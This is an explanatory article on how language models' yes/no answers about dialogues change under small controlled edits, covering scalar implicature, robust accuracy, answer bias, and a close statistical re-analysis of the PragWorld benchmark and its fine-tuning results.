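# How language models' answers about a conversation change when the conversation is slightly edited

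## How a small edit can test whether a model follows a conversation

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a model correctly answers a question about a conversation, the answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have kept a record of who and what is where as the text went on, which researchers call entity tracking, or it may have matched words in the question to words in the conversation. To tell these apart, researchers make a controlled edit, changing one word or phrase and nothing else, and then ask the same question again.

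In an invented four-line conversation, Ana asks where the fruit went, and Ben replies, "Lucas put the melons and all of the apples in the kitchen." Ana then asks about Mia, and Ben answers, "Mia put three plums in the garage." The model must say whether Lucas put the melons and all of the apples in the kitchen, and the correct answer is yes. Here are five edits, each applied to the original conversation.

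| Edit | What Ben says after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Lucas didn't put the melons and all of the apples in the kitchen." | No |
| Swapped names | "Mia put the melons and all of the apples in the kitchen." "Lucas put three plums in the garage." | No |
| Changed number | "Mia put five plums in the garage." | Yes |
| "All" to "some" | "Lucas put the melons and some of the apples in the kitchen." | No, as most listeners would take it |
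| "And" to "or" | "Lucas put the melons or all of the apples in the kitchen." | No, as most listeners would take it |

The question repeats Ben's sentence on purpose. Swapping the names keeps every word of the original, so a program that only checked for shared words would still answer yes. The model also can't use stored knowledge (what it learned in training) to determine where Lucas put the apples.

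Four of these edits change the correct answer (answer-changing edits), while changing the number leaves it the same (an answer-preserving edit). A model can fail by keeping an answer that should change (still saying yes after the names are swapped) or by changing an answer that should stay the same (switching to no because Mia had five plums).

An answer-preserving edit can still change the facts. Changing three plums to five, for example, would change the answer if the question were how many plums Mia put in the garage. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) rely on this distinction for logic puzzles in *Beyond Surface Forms*. They might move a blue book from the right of a yellow book to its left, and they count the edit as answer-preserving only if a solver program confirms that the solution to the whole puzzle stays the same.

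### What "some" and "or" convey

The last two rows of the table depend on an inference that Ben's words do not guarantee. The philosopher H. P. Grice introduced the term implicature for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. Alan will infer that she is not going, though she has not said so.

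With "some" the inference is more regular. John Stuart Mill described it in an 1867 passage that appears in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. A person who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, because a speaker who had would probably have said so. This is a scalar implicature, in which the listener infers from a weaker word that a stronger one does not apply. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes tests that use only "some" and "all", because the strength of the inference varies from one pair of words to another.

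Such sentences therefore have two readings. The literal reading follows logic alone, so "some" allows "all" and "or" allows "both". The pragmatic reading is what a listener would normally take the speaker to mean, so "some" means "some but not all" and "or" means "one but not both". Ben's edited sentences leave the question open on the literal reading, because Lucas may have put every apple in the kitchen, but on the pragmatic reading the answer is no.

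Grice kept "not all" and "not both" out of the literal meaning of "some" and "or" because a speaker can take them back without contradiction. A speaker can say that some athletes smoke and then add that indeed all do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disjunction notes that one can also say that Mary invited John or Bill or both. A later remark that takes back the inference is called a cancellation. The inference is also weaker when the speaker is poorly informed, and Mill had already made it a condition that the speaker knew whether those were all the children. If Ben only glanced into the kitchen, he may convey only that he doesn't know about the rest when he says "some of the apples".

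A test that accepts only yes or no does not allow the answer "the conversation leaves it open", so its designers must choose one reading of an ambiguous word. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of edited dialogues, uses the pragmatic reading for both words. A model that uses the logical reading of "some", which is "at least one and possibly all", can therefore lose points even when it has taken the edit into account.

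### Early experiments on dialogue systems

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue systems for over-stability (the answer stays the same when it should change) and over-sensitivity (the answer changes when it should stay the same). In their example, a customer says "I want some coffee", which is then edited to "I don't want some coffee". Many replies to the edited sentence are acceptable, but the system should not respond by bringing coffee.

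Niu and Bansal trained their models, now long obsolete, on chats in which people help each other with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. They negated the first verb in each utterance, had a model write the next reply, and compared it with the human reply from the unedited chat. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of the human reply's technical terms that the model used with the share of the model's technical terms that were in the human reply. A lower score after the edit is better, because a model that takes the negation into account should write a different reply. One of the two models was over-stable. Its score went from 5.94 to 6.06 for technical verbs and from 3.52 to 3.42 for technical nouns, and neither change was statistically significant. The same model was also over-sensitive, since its scores fell to 4.25 and 2.48 when a paraphrasing program reworded the chats,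 which should have made little difference.

Scores this low, out of a possible 100, are a weak measure of an edit's effect because a reply that barely resembles the human one has little room to get worse. But Niu and Bansal also measured the similarity between the model's replies before and after each edit, and found the same pattern. The similarity was 0.69 after negation and 0.40 after paraphrase, so the replies changed more when the wording changed than when the meaning reversed.

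Their other experiment is easier to interpret. Two bots each hold a private list and chat to find the one entry that both lists contain. With the chat intact they succeeded 94% of the time. Niu and Bansal then replaced every word with a random one, except the names of entities such as schools and companies, and the bots succeeded 95% of the time. Apart from the names, the conversation was doing no work. (With the names randomised too, the rate was still 82%, because a bot can also simply propose entries from its list.)

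Conversational question answering had the same problem a few years later. In *Can Question Rewriting Help Conversational Question Answering?*, Ishii, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that capital letters alone lowered one model's F1 from 84.5 to 74.8. They also found that replacing "everybody" with "everyone" in one question lowered the score for its answer from 0.91 to 0.

Those results come from older models, but newer models still show both failures. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed an originally correct answer under negation in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a program to replace words with synonyms throughout MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and the accuracy of 23 models fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. The test relies on the judgement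 that these edits should not change the answer, and some of the drop probably comes from flawed edits. In the paper's example, the program changed "Hierarchy of needs", the fixed name of Abraham Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too.

### What one can infer from the answers

Suppose a model answers yes to the fruit question and yes again after the names are swapped. The names did not decide the second answer, because the correct answer is now no. We can conclude this without knowing how the model works, as long as the answer key is correct. But the swap may still have made the model less sure of yes without changing its answer, and failing on one conversation does not show that it will fail on another.

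If a model's answer changes correctly after an edit, we can conclude much less, because a simple rule can produce the same change. For example, a program could answer no whenever the text contains "not" or "n't" and yes otherwise. It would answer correctly for both the original conversation and the negated one without following either. Putting the negation where it doesn't affect the answer exposes the rule. After "Mia didn't put three plums in the garage", the correct answer is still yes, but the program answers no. Other rules of this kind will pass that test but fail another.

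In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited items from ten existing test sets, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. Models performed up to 25% worse on the edited items. They write that such tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that the tests can reveal a gap in a model's abilities but cannot rule one out, because nobody can write out every nearby variant of a text.

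They also proposed to credit a model only when it gets every version in a group right. Robust accuracy applies the same idea by measuring the share of original conversations for which the model answers the original and all of its edited versions correctly. This measure is strict, and it gets stricter as the number of edits grows. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly, it would pass a group of two versions 81% of the time and a group of six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real errors are not independent, but robust accuracies are still hard to compare between tests with different numbers of edits.

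### A model that always answers "no"

Answer bias is a model's tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the text. In the extreme case, a model answers no to everything. If that model is tested on 100 conversations, each in three versions (the original, one with an answer-changing edit and one with an answer-preserving edit), its scores depend entirely on how many of the originals have yes as the correct answer.

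| Correct answers to the originals | Right on originals | Right after answer-changing edits | Right after answer-preserving edits | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 yes, 50 no | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80 yes, 20 no | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 20 yes, 80 no | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

In the middle row, the model scores 80% on answer-changing edits even though it never changes its answer. Robust accuracy reveals this failure because every conversation here has one version whose answer is yes, which the model gets wrong. If the designers left out the answer-changing edits, robust accuracy would no longer reveal the failure and would be 50%, 20% and 80% in the three rows.

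Real models come close to this. In the tests of Vashistha and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.2-3B was right on 98.65% of the questions whose answer was no and 16.97% of those whose answer was yes. Judged by its average, about 58%, it looks like a mediocre reader rather than a model that usually answers no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore takes the lower of the two figures, which gives a completely biased model a score of zero. The same paper reports that extreme biases persist in current models, some of them towards yes.

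A bias toward answering "no" need not come from the word itself. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer no when they lack the knowledge to answer, and that supplying relevant text or offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduces this bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates three things that a yes/no answer combines: the verdict, the word that expresses it, and that option's position in the list. To find out which of these a model favours, an experimenter has to vary them one at a time.

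### Why averages are not enough

Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same when individual answers change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. When Thatikonda and colleagues applied answer-preserving edits to a set of logic problems, the accuracy of the model Gemma3-27B only went from 81.20% to 82.05%, but it got some problems wrong that it had solved before and solved others it had missed. They measure these changes with the flip rate, which is the share of all problems that switched in either direction.

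Some answers flip even when the added text is meaningless. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of made-up words in front of exam questions. They asked each question 20 times with the strings and 20 times without, and subtracted the variation expected from chance. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But on one of them, GPQA, its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 12.2 points on average. For Mistral Large 3, the corresponding drop was 53.2 points. The affected questions were mostly different from model to model.

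Answer-preserving edits serve as a control for answer-changing ones. If a model changes its answer after 30% of answer-changing edits and 25% of answer-preserving edits, most of the changes in the first group are poor evidence that it followed the edit. The control works best when the two kinds of edit are similar in size and position.

### Terms for what happens inside a model

Some researchers look for the source of a failure inside the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a text and copy internal values from one run into the other to see which values change the answer. Reasoning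 models also produce intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, cut these traces short at successive points and asked for an answer at each to find where a model's reading of "some" or "or" changes.

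## The PragWorld benchmark, which makes seven kinds of edit to a dialogue

Vashistha and colleagues released the PragWorld benchmark in November 2025 and presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026. It consists of dialogues between two people, edited versions of those dialogues, and a yes/no question about each version. They wanted to know whether a model keeps a record of the people, objects and places in a conversation, which they call a local world model, and updates it when a detail changes. They conclude that the models they tested struggle to do this.

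The PragWorld paper's tables support a narrower conclusion. The models often answered incorrectly on at least one version of a dialogue, but the edited versions were only slightly harder for them than the originals. GPT-3.5 made a large share of its errors on one type of question.

### The two collections of dialogues

Most of the hand-edited dialogues come from *GRICE* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of computer-generated dialogues. The program sets up a small simulated world in which people put objects in various rooms, then fills in sentence templates to make a dialogue in which Alice asks about this world and Bob answers, often indirectly. When Alice asks whether he put the apples in the kitchen, Bob may reply that he was in the living room, which conveys that he didn't. If he says that Jack was in the kitchen or the bedroom, he conveys that he isn't sure which. The English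 is stiff (people "journeyed" to the front yard), but the program has a record of the facts behind every sentence.

Some GRICE questions ask what a speaker knows, such as whether Bob knows where the oranges are. Zheng and colleagues measured human accuracy at 97.5% on test questions from a sample of 100 dialogues, while the best model they trained reached 73%.

The other dialogues are more natural. *CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022) contains 5,672 two-person dialogues from three existing collections, which include everyday conversations and exams in English as a foreign language. Annotators wrote a sentence about the cause of a remark, what would happen next, what had to be true beforehand, what motivated the speaker, or how the listener would feel. About 80% of these inferences were speculative, because the dialogue did not contain the answer.

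None of those five questions can be answered yes or no, so PragWorld's yes/no questions about CICERO dialogues are presumably new. In one dialogue, a patient with a stomach ache tells a doctor that he ate only bananas that evening and that they were a bit green. The question is whether he ate ripe bananas in the evening.

### The seven edits

Vashistha and colleagues give an example of each edit.

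| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Did Noah leave oranges in the garage? "He didn't." | "He did." |
| Variable substitution | Did you leave oranges in the garage? "I left the watermelons there." | "I left the oranges there." |
| Variable swap | A asks about oranges, and B answers that he left the watermelons there. | A asks about watermelons, and B answers that he left the oranges there. |
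| Quantity change | "Two are there." | "Three are there." |
| Quantifier change | "All grapefruits are in the playroom." | "Some grapefruits are in the playroom." |
| Logical connective change | Jack put apples and oranges in the backyard. | Jack put apples or oranges in the backyard. |
| Inconsistent data | There is a birthday cake with fifty candles. | The cake also changes colour whenever someone claps. |

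A substitution replaces one name or thing with another, while a swap exchanges two already in the dialogue. The last edit adds a clause that conflicts with common sense, to test whether the model relies on general knowledge, such as facts about ordinary cakes, instead of the dialogue.

Because the effect of an edit depends on the question, the same type of edit appears among both the answer-changing and the answer-preserving ones.

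### Who edited the dialogues and set the answers

The benchmark has two parts, called splits. For the manual split, Vashistha and colleagues chose 77 dialogues (44 from GRICE and 33 from CICERO) and edited them by hand. One author annotated each example, and another checked that the edit was small and meaningful, that the answer followed from the edited text, and that the result made sense. They kept an example only if both agreed.

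This is a reasonable procedure for 500 examples, but they do not report how often the two disagreed, and they did not ask outsiders to answer the finished questions. The closest thing to a human baseline is the human score on GRICE, which covers neither the edits nor the CICERO dialogues. Without a human baseline for those, it is unclear how many of the models' errors come from questions that people would also dispute.

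The paper describes all 500 examples as altered, but its percentages fit 98 originals and 402 edited versions. For example, GPT-3.5's score of 71.43% on the originals is 70 out of 98. A group therefore has about five versions on average, the original and four edits. There are more originals than seed dialogues, presumably because some dialogues come with more than one question.

For the synthetic split, GPT-4 Turbo wrote new dialogues in the style of 104 seed dialogues, and simple programs then edited them. One program raises or lowers a randomly chosen number, so "four" can become anything from one to eight. Another picks a random sentence with "all" or "some" and swaps that word for the other, and a third does the same with "and" and "or". This split has no negations and no inconsistent data.

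The questions about the GRICE-style dialogues in this split follow three templates:

- Did Lucas place six apples in the kitchen?
- Did Lucas place all apples in the kitchen?
- Did Lucas place some apples in the kitchen?

The correct answers were set by hand here too. The split has 2,114 examples, and the correct answer is yes for 1,074 of them and no for 1,040. The manual split has a wider range of questions. Besides the three templates, it includes plain questions about whether Lucas put apples in the kitchen, whether he is sure where they are, whether he knows who put them there, and other things, such as whether a speaker is interested in a sales job.

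### The scores

The main score is robust accuracy. The other six are ordinary accuracies on different subsets.

| Score | Which answers it covers |
|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Unedited dialogues |
| Altered accuracy | All edited dialogues |
| Flip accuracy | Dialogues with an answer-changing edit |
| Invariant accuracy | Dialogues with an answer-preserving edit |
| Yes accuracy | All versions whose correct answer is yes |
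| No accuracy | All versions whose correct answer is no |

Despite its name, flip accuracy does not measure whether the model's answer flipped, so answer bias can raise or lower it.

### Results on the manual split

Each model read the dialogue and then the question. The prompt told it to write yes or no on the first line and explain afterwards, so it could not reason in writing before it answered. Here are the results for ten of the fourteen models, in percent.

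| Model | Robust | Original | Altered | Flip | Invariant | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.3 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 10.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.4 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 63.3 | 48.4 | 17.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 56.1 | 68.5 | 93.5 | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 47.7 | 96.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.9 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 93.7 |
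| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 46.9 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 54.9 | 94.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.0 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.1 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.2 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 70.8 | 93.3 |

Robust accuracy ranges from 14.29% for Llama-3.2-1B to 61.22% for Llama-3.3-70B, so even the best model missed at least one version in more than a third of the groups. Vashistha and colleagues point out that the small Phi models did better than GPT-3.5. Phi-3.5-mini's lead was six of the 98 groups, or about six percentage points. The difference between the smallest and largest Llama models is far too big to be due to chance, but the order of the middle models could easily change with another set of dialogues.

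The ranking also depends on the score. One score, which penalises answer bias, takes the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". On this score, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (70.9%) is level with Llama-3.3-70B (70.8%), although DeepSeek's robust accuracy is 14 points lower.

The edits did little to lower the models' accuracy. GPT-3.5 went from 71.4% on the original dialogues to 70.9% on the edited ones, and none of the fourteen models lost more than 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy should fall sharply if models rely on a fixed impression of the original dialogue and miss the changes.

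GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on answer-changing edits (71.9%) than on answer-preserving ones (69.2%). A model that ignored every edit and repeated its original answers would do much worse on the answer-changing edits, because it would be right only where it had been wrong before. With GPT-3.5's accuracy on the original dialogues, it would score about 29% on those edits.

That comparison flatters the models somewhat. Llama-3.2-3B answered no to 90% of all the questions and still scored 63.3% after answer-changing edits, which suggests that these edits lead to "no" more often than to "yes". Measured against this near-constant answer, GPT-3.5's lead is only about nine points. Llama-3.3-70B's lead of 18 points is better evidence that a model took the edits into account. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the opposite bias, towards yes, and for it the answer-changing edits look harder (56.1% against 68.5%). For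 strongly biased models, then, the gap between the two scores mostly reflects the bias. (The percentages also fit 139 answer-changing and 273 answer-preserving versions, ten more than the 402 edited ones, so a few may count twice.)

### What robust accuracy would be if errors were independent

If the edits cost so little, why is robust accuracy so low? Part of the reason is the size of the groups. With an average of 4.1 edited versions per original, and errors that fall independently of one another, the expected robust accuracy is

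original accuracy × (altered accuracy)^4.1

For GPT-3.5 this gives 0.714 × 0.709^4.1, or about 17%, far below its actual robust accuracy of 42.9%. The calculation treats all groups as equal in size. Unequal groups would raise the expected figure, but not enough to explain the difference. If half the groups had one edit and half had seven, it would be about 29%.

The same holds for the other models. The last two columns split each model's failed groups into those where it got the original wrong and those where it got the original right but at least one edited version wrong.

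| Model | Robust accuracy | Expected with independent errors | Groups failed on the original | Groups failed only after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.3% | 2.6% | 50 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.9% | 17.4% | 28 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 19.5% | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.1% | 26.0% | 21 | 23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.2% | 33.7% | 17 | 21 |

A model therefore tends to get most versions of a dialogue right or most of them wrong, as one would expect if some dialogues or questions are hard for it. In half of the groups that GPT-3.5 failed, it had already answered incorrectly on the original dialogue. Those failures show a weakness in reading the dialogue or the question, but they are not evidence that small edits cause errors.

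The other half are evidence of fragility. GPT-3.5 answered 70 originals correctly but missed at least one edited version in 28 of those groups. Each group has about four edited versions, so GPT-3.5 got an edited version right roughly 88% of the time when it had got the original right. The equivalent figure for Llama-3.3-70B is about 93%. These estimates are rough because they assume groups of equal size and independent errors within each group, but they describe the fragility better than the robust accuracies do. The models were somewhat fragile, but much less so than their robust accuracies of 43% and 61% suggest.

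Robust accuracy is higher on the synthetic split, at 67.2% for GPT-3.5, but it is also a less reliable measure there. Llama-3.2-1B passed 47.8% of the groups even though it got only 22% of the "yes" questions right. This is probably because the correct answer in many groups is no for every version, so a model that nearly always answers no passes them regardless of what the dialogue says. The program that swaps names makes such groups common because it gives priority to swapping people or things that the question is not about. All ten models in Vashistha and colleagues' main results for this split scored lower on edited dialogues than on originals, by 2.5 to 5.9 points. The drop is more consistent than on the manual split, though these accuracies don't quite reconcile with the yes and no accuracies for the same examples.

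### Questions about who is "sure"

GPT-3.5 got 145 of the 500 questions on the manual split wrong, and 131 of those errors were on questions whose correct answer was yes. Differences between types of question explain much of this imbalance.

| Type of question | Right when the answer is yes | Right when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone "sure"? | 0 of 57 | 33 of 33 |
| Does someone "know"? | 24 of 49 | 29 of 34 |
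| Names only a thing ("apples") | 41 of 66 | 53 of 56 |
| "Some" | 15 of 17 | 5 of 5 |
| "All" | 0 of 1 | 5 of 5 |
| A number | 3 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Other | 63 of 81 | 76 of 82 |

GPT-3.5 answered "no" to all 90 questions about whether someone is sure, and 57 of those answers were wrong. These questions made up 18% of the total but 39% of its errors. Without them, its overall accuracy would be 78.5% instead of 71%, and its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" would be 66% instead of 53%.

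These errors may have a cause other than losing track of objects. In GRICE, a speaker who says that the apples are in the kitchen or the bedroom conveys that he is not sure. The answer key evidently treats other speakers as sure, although a person who says "They are in the kitchen" does not say that he is sure. A model that answers yes only when a speaker states his certainty would answer no every time, even if it tracked the apples correctly. A general preference for "no" would produce the same row of the table. To distinguish these explanations, one could ask GPT-3.5 where the apples are in the same dialogues, or ask whether the speaker is unsure, which would reverse the correct answers.

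The "sure" questions probably also explain some of the clustering. If the questions in a group ask whether Lucas is sure of something in several versions of one dialogue, and the correct answer is usually yes, a model that always answers no will get nearly all of them wrong.

GPT-3.5's tendency to answer "no" also depended on the wording of the question. The GRICE-style part of the synthetic split has 394 questions with "all" and 394 with "some". GPT-3.5 answered yes to 59 of the "all" questions, when the correct number was 126, and to 366 of the "some" questions, when the correct number was 357. So it answered yes too rarely to "all" questions and, if anything, too often to "some" questions. Its yes and no accuracies for the whole benchmark average over these opposite tendencies.

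Some reluctance about "all" is understandable. In one synthetic dialogue, Bob says that Sophia took the eggplants to the lounge, and later that all of the eggplants are there. The question is whether Sophia placed all of them in the lounge. Most readers would answer yes, but someone else could have brought a few.

### Two other explanations for the errors

Vashistha and colleagues also checked whether pronouns caused the errors. GRICE dialogues are full of words such as "he", "them" and "there", and a model that connects one of these to the wrong person or room will get the answer wrong. The researchers checked 200 GRICE questions and found that 71 required working out what such a word referred to. GPT-3.5 got 47 of those 71 right (66%) and 72 of the other 129 right (56%), so pronouns don't explain its low score.

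The paper reports that models fail to update their record of the dialogue in 40.5% of cases in this check. That figure is the share of wrong answers, 81 out of 200. It counts an error on a "sure" question the same as an error about where the plums went, so it can't show that failed updating caused the errors. In a separate test of whether models can recall who and what is where as a dialogue grows longer, GPT-3.5 got 86% of the questions right, which also suggests that lost facts were only part of its difficulty.

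Dialogue length may also affect accuracy. GPT-3.5's yes accuracy on the manual split was 56% for dialogues of fewer than 11 utterances, 93% for those of 11 to 15, and 39% for longer ones. Its no accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% throughout. A burden on memory should not make the shortest dialogues harder than those of middle length. GRICE's programs typically generated ten questions and ten answers per dialogue, so the long dialogues probably come mostly from GRICE, which has questions about who is sure and who knows. But even if all 57 "sure" questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong were about long dialogues, its yes accuracy on the remaining questions about those dialogues would be only about 58%, so length may still play some part.

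### GPT-3.5's results by type of edit

Vashistha and colleagues report GPT-3.5's accuracy for each kind of edit. They publish no counts for the manual split, so the last column below, which is not in their table, gives the smallest number of "yes" questions that could produce the reported percentage.

| Edit | Manual, yes | Manual, no | Synthetic, yes | Synthetic, no | Fewest "yes" questions, manual |
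|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 60.4% | 92.5% | 81.4% | 93.0% | 48 |
| Negation | 52.4% | 100% | – | – | 21 |
| Variable substitution | 50.9% | 98.0% | 80.2% | 89.9% | 57 |
| Variable swap | 37.5% | 92.3% | 76.2% | 88.2% | 8 |
| Quantity change | 48.5% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 92.8% | 33 |
| Quantifier change | 53.9% | 88.5% | 80.4% | 92.6% | 13 |
| Logical connective change | 75.0% | 100% | 81.0% | 92.1% | 4 |
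| Inconsistent data | 80.0% | 90.9% | – | – | 5 |

The percentages in the first column may be based on very few questions. The 37.5% for swaps could be three right answers out of eight, and the 75% for "and" and "or" could be three out of four. The true counts may be multiples of these, but if there were only eight questions, a single answer would change the result by 12.5 points. A large difference between two rows could also arise because one has a few "sure" questions and the other has none, rather than because of the edit.

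Two patterns are more reliable. GPT-3.5 did worse on "yes" questions than on "no" questions in every row, including the one for unedited dialogues, so whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no" mattered more than the type of edit. Its accuracy on "yes" questions was also lowest after swaps on both splits. On the synthetic split, which has many more examples, GPT-3.5 scored about five points lower after a swap than on the original dialogues, on both "yes" and "no" questions. This would fit a model that relies partly on matching words, since a swap keeps all the same words.

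The breakdown covers only GPT-3.5. For Phi-3.5-mini, the paper also reports how switching off parts of single layers affects the model's answers for each type of edit. Retraining the smaller models on the synthetic split raises their robust accuracy on the manual split.

### How the answer key treats "some"

In the dialogues, Vashistha and colleagues give "some" its pragmatic reading, "not all", but in the questions they give it its literal reading. They define a question such as "Did Lucas place some apples in the kitchen?" as asking whether a statement applies to "at least one member of a group". If the dialogue says that Lucas placed all of the apples there, the correct answer is therefore yes, though under the pragmatic reading it would be no.

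The counts fit the literal definition, since 357 of the 394 synthetic "some" questions have yes as the correct answer. But they don't show how the authors labelled each case where the dialogue says "all", and the paper gives no example of one. GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 14 of the 37 "some" questions labelled "no". If the authors labelled any of those 37 "no" because the dialogue says "all", a yes from GPT-3.5 on that question was correct under their stated definition.

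A model that does well on PragWorld must therefore interpret "some" as "not all" when a speaker in the dialogue says it, but as "at least one" when it appears in the question. People may well do the same, depending on what the questioner seems to want to know, but the choice between the two readings is disputed.

### The age of the models

The version of GPT-3.5 tested dates from December 2023, and the newest model, Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024. Most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training), and none of the models tested is a reasoning model. Within the Llama family, robust accuracy rose steeply with size, from 14% at 1 billion parameters to 61% at 70 billion, which gives some reason to expect higher scores from today's much stronger models.

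The project page by Vashistha and colleagues lists results only for the same models. *Factuality Evaluation Using Reasoning and World Modeling* (Vashistha, 2026), a short summary of doctoral research, repeats that models are not robustly accurate but reports no new experiments. The strongest model used in the project, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the synthetic dialogues but was not tested.

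## Retraining on edited dialogues and looking for the layers that cause errors

Vashistha and colleagues also searched some of their models for the layers that cause the errors, and tried to remove the errors by further training. Retraining on PragWorld's synthetic dialogues raised robust accuracy on the hand-edited ones, in one model from 20% to 49%. But most of that model's extra correct answers can be explained by a weaker preference for "no", and the layer experiments are too limited to show which layers are responsible for errors.

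### Retraining on the synthetic dialogues

Retraining eight models with three passes through the 2,114 synthetic examples raised robust accuracy on the manual split for all eight. The retraining used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Robust accuracy rose from 48.98% to 59.18% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.41% to 48.98% for Llama-3.2-3B.

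Before retraining, Llama-3.2-3B answered no to nearly every question. Retraining raised its correct answers from 47 to 177 (16.97% to 63.9%) on the 277 questions whose answer is yes, but lowered them from 220 to 195 (98.65% to 87.44%) on the 223 whose answer is no. These changes would be consistent with the model simply becoming more likely to say yes.

Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology, can separate a change of this kind from real improvement. It distinguishes a judge's sensitivity (how well the judge tells two kinds of case apart) from the criterion (how readily the judge gives one answer rather than the other). Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies it to the answers of language models. The usual measure of sensitivity is

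d′ = z(accuracy on "yes" questions) − z(1 − accuracy on "no" questions)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0 however often it says yes, and a model that only becomes readier to say yes keeps the d′ it had. The last column below is not in the PragWorld paper but follows from its figures.

| Model | Robust accuracy, % | "Yes" accuracy, % | "No" accuracy, % | d′ |
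|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.3 → 32.7 | 10.8 → 59.2 | 96.0 → 78.9 | 0.51 → 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.4 → 49.0 | 17.0 → 63.9 | 98.7 → 87.4 | 1.26 → 1.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 → 59.2 | 54.9 → 79.1 | 94.6 → 84.3 | 1.73 → 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.4 → 22.5 | 57.0 → 44.8 | 54.7 → 73.1 | 0.30 → 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.5 → 48.0 | 93.5 → 71.1 | 28.3 → 76.2 | 0.94 → 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 → 55.1 | 47.7 → 70.0 | 96.0 → 91.0 | 1.69 → 1.87 |
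| Phi-3-mini | 48.0 → 50.0 | 55.6 → 66.4 | 96.9 → 91.0 | 2.00 → 1.77 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.0 → 52.0 | 66.1 → 70.8 | 86.1 → 86.6 | 1.50 → 1.65 |

If Llama-3.2-3B had kept its old sensitivity and changed only its criterion, it would have answered about 59% of the "yes" questions and 85% of the "no" questions correctly, and its overall accuracy would have risen from 53% to about 71%. It actually rose to 74%, so the change in bias accounts for roughly 17 of the 21 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it accounts for about 8 of the 9 points. The remainder is uncertain for Llama-3.2-3B because its starting d′ depends on three wrong answers to "no" questions. That d′ would have been 1.14 with one more error or 1.41 with one fewer.

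Robust accuracy can't be divided this way without the individual answers, but a weaker bias should raise it too. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two weakest Llama and Qwen models with a strong bias, did gain noticeably in sensitivity. Phi-3-mini lost some sensitivity, although its robust accuracy rose by two groups.

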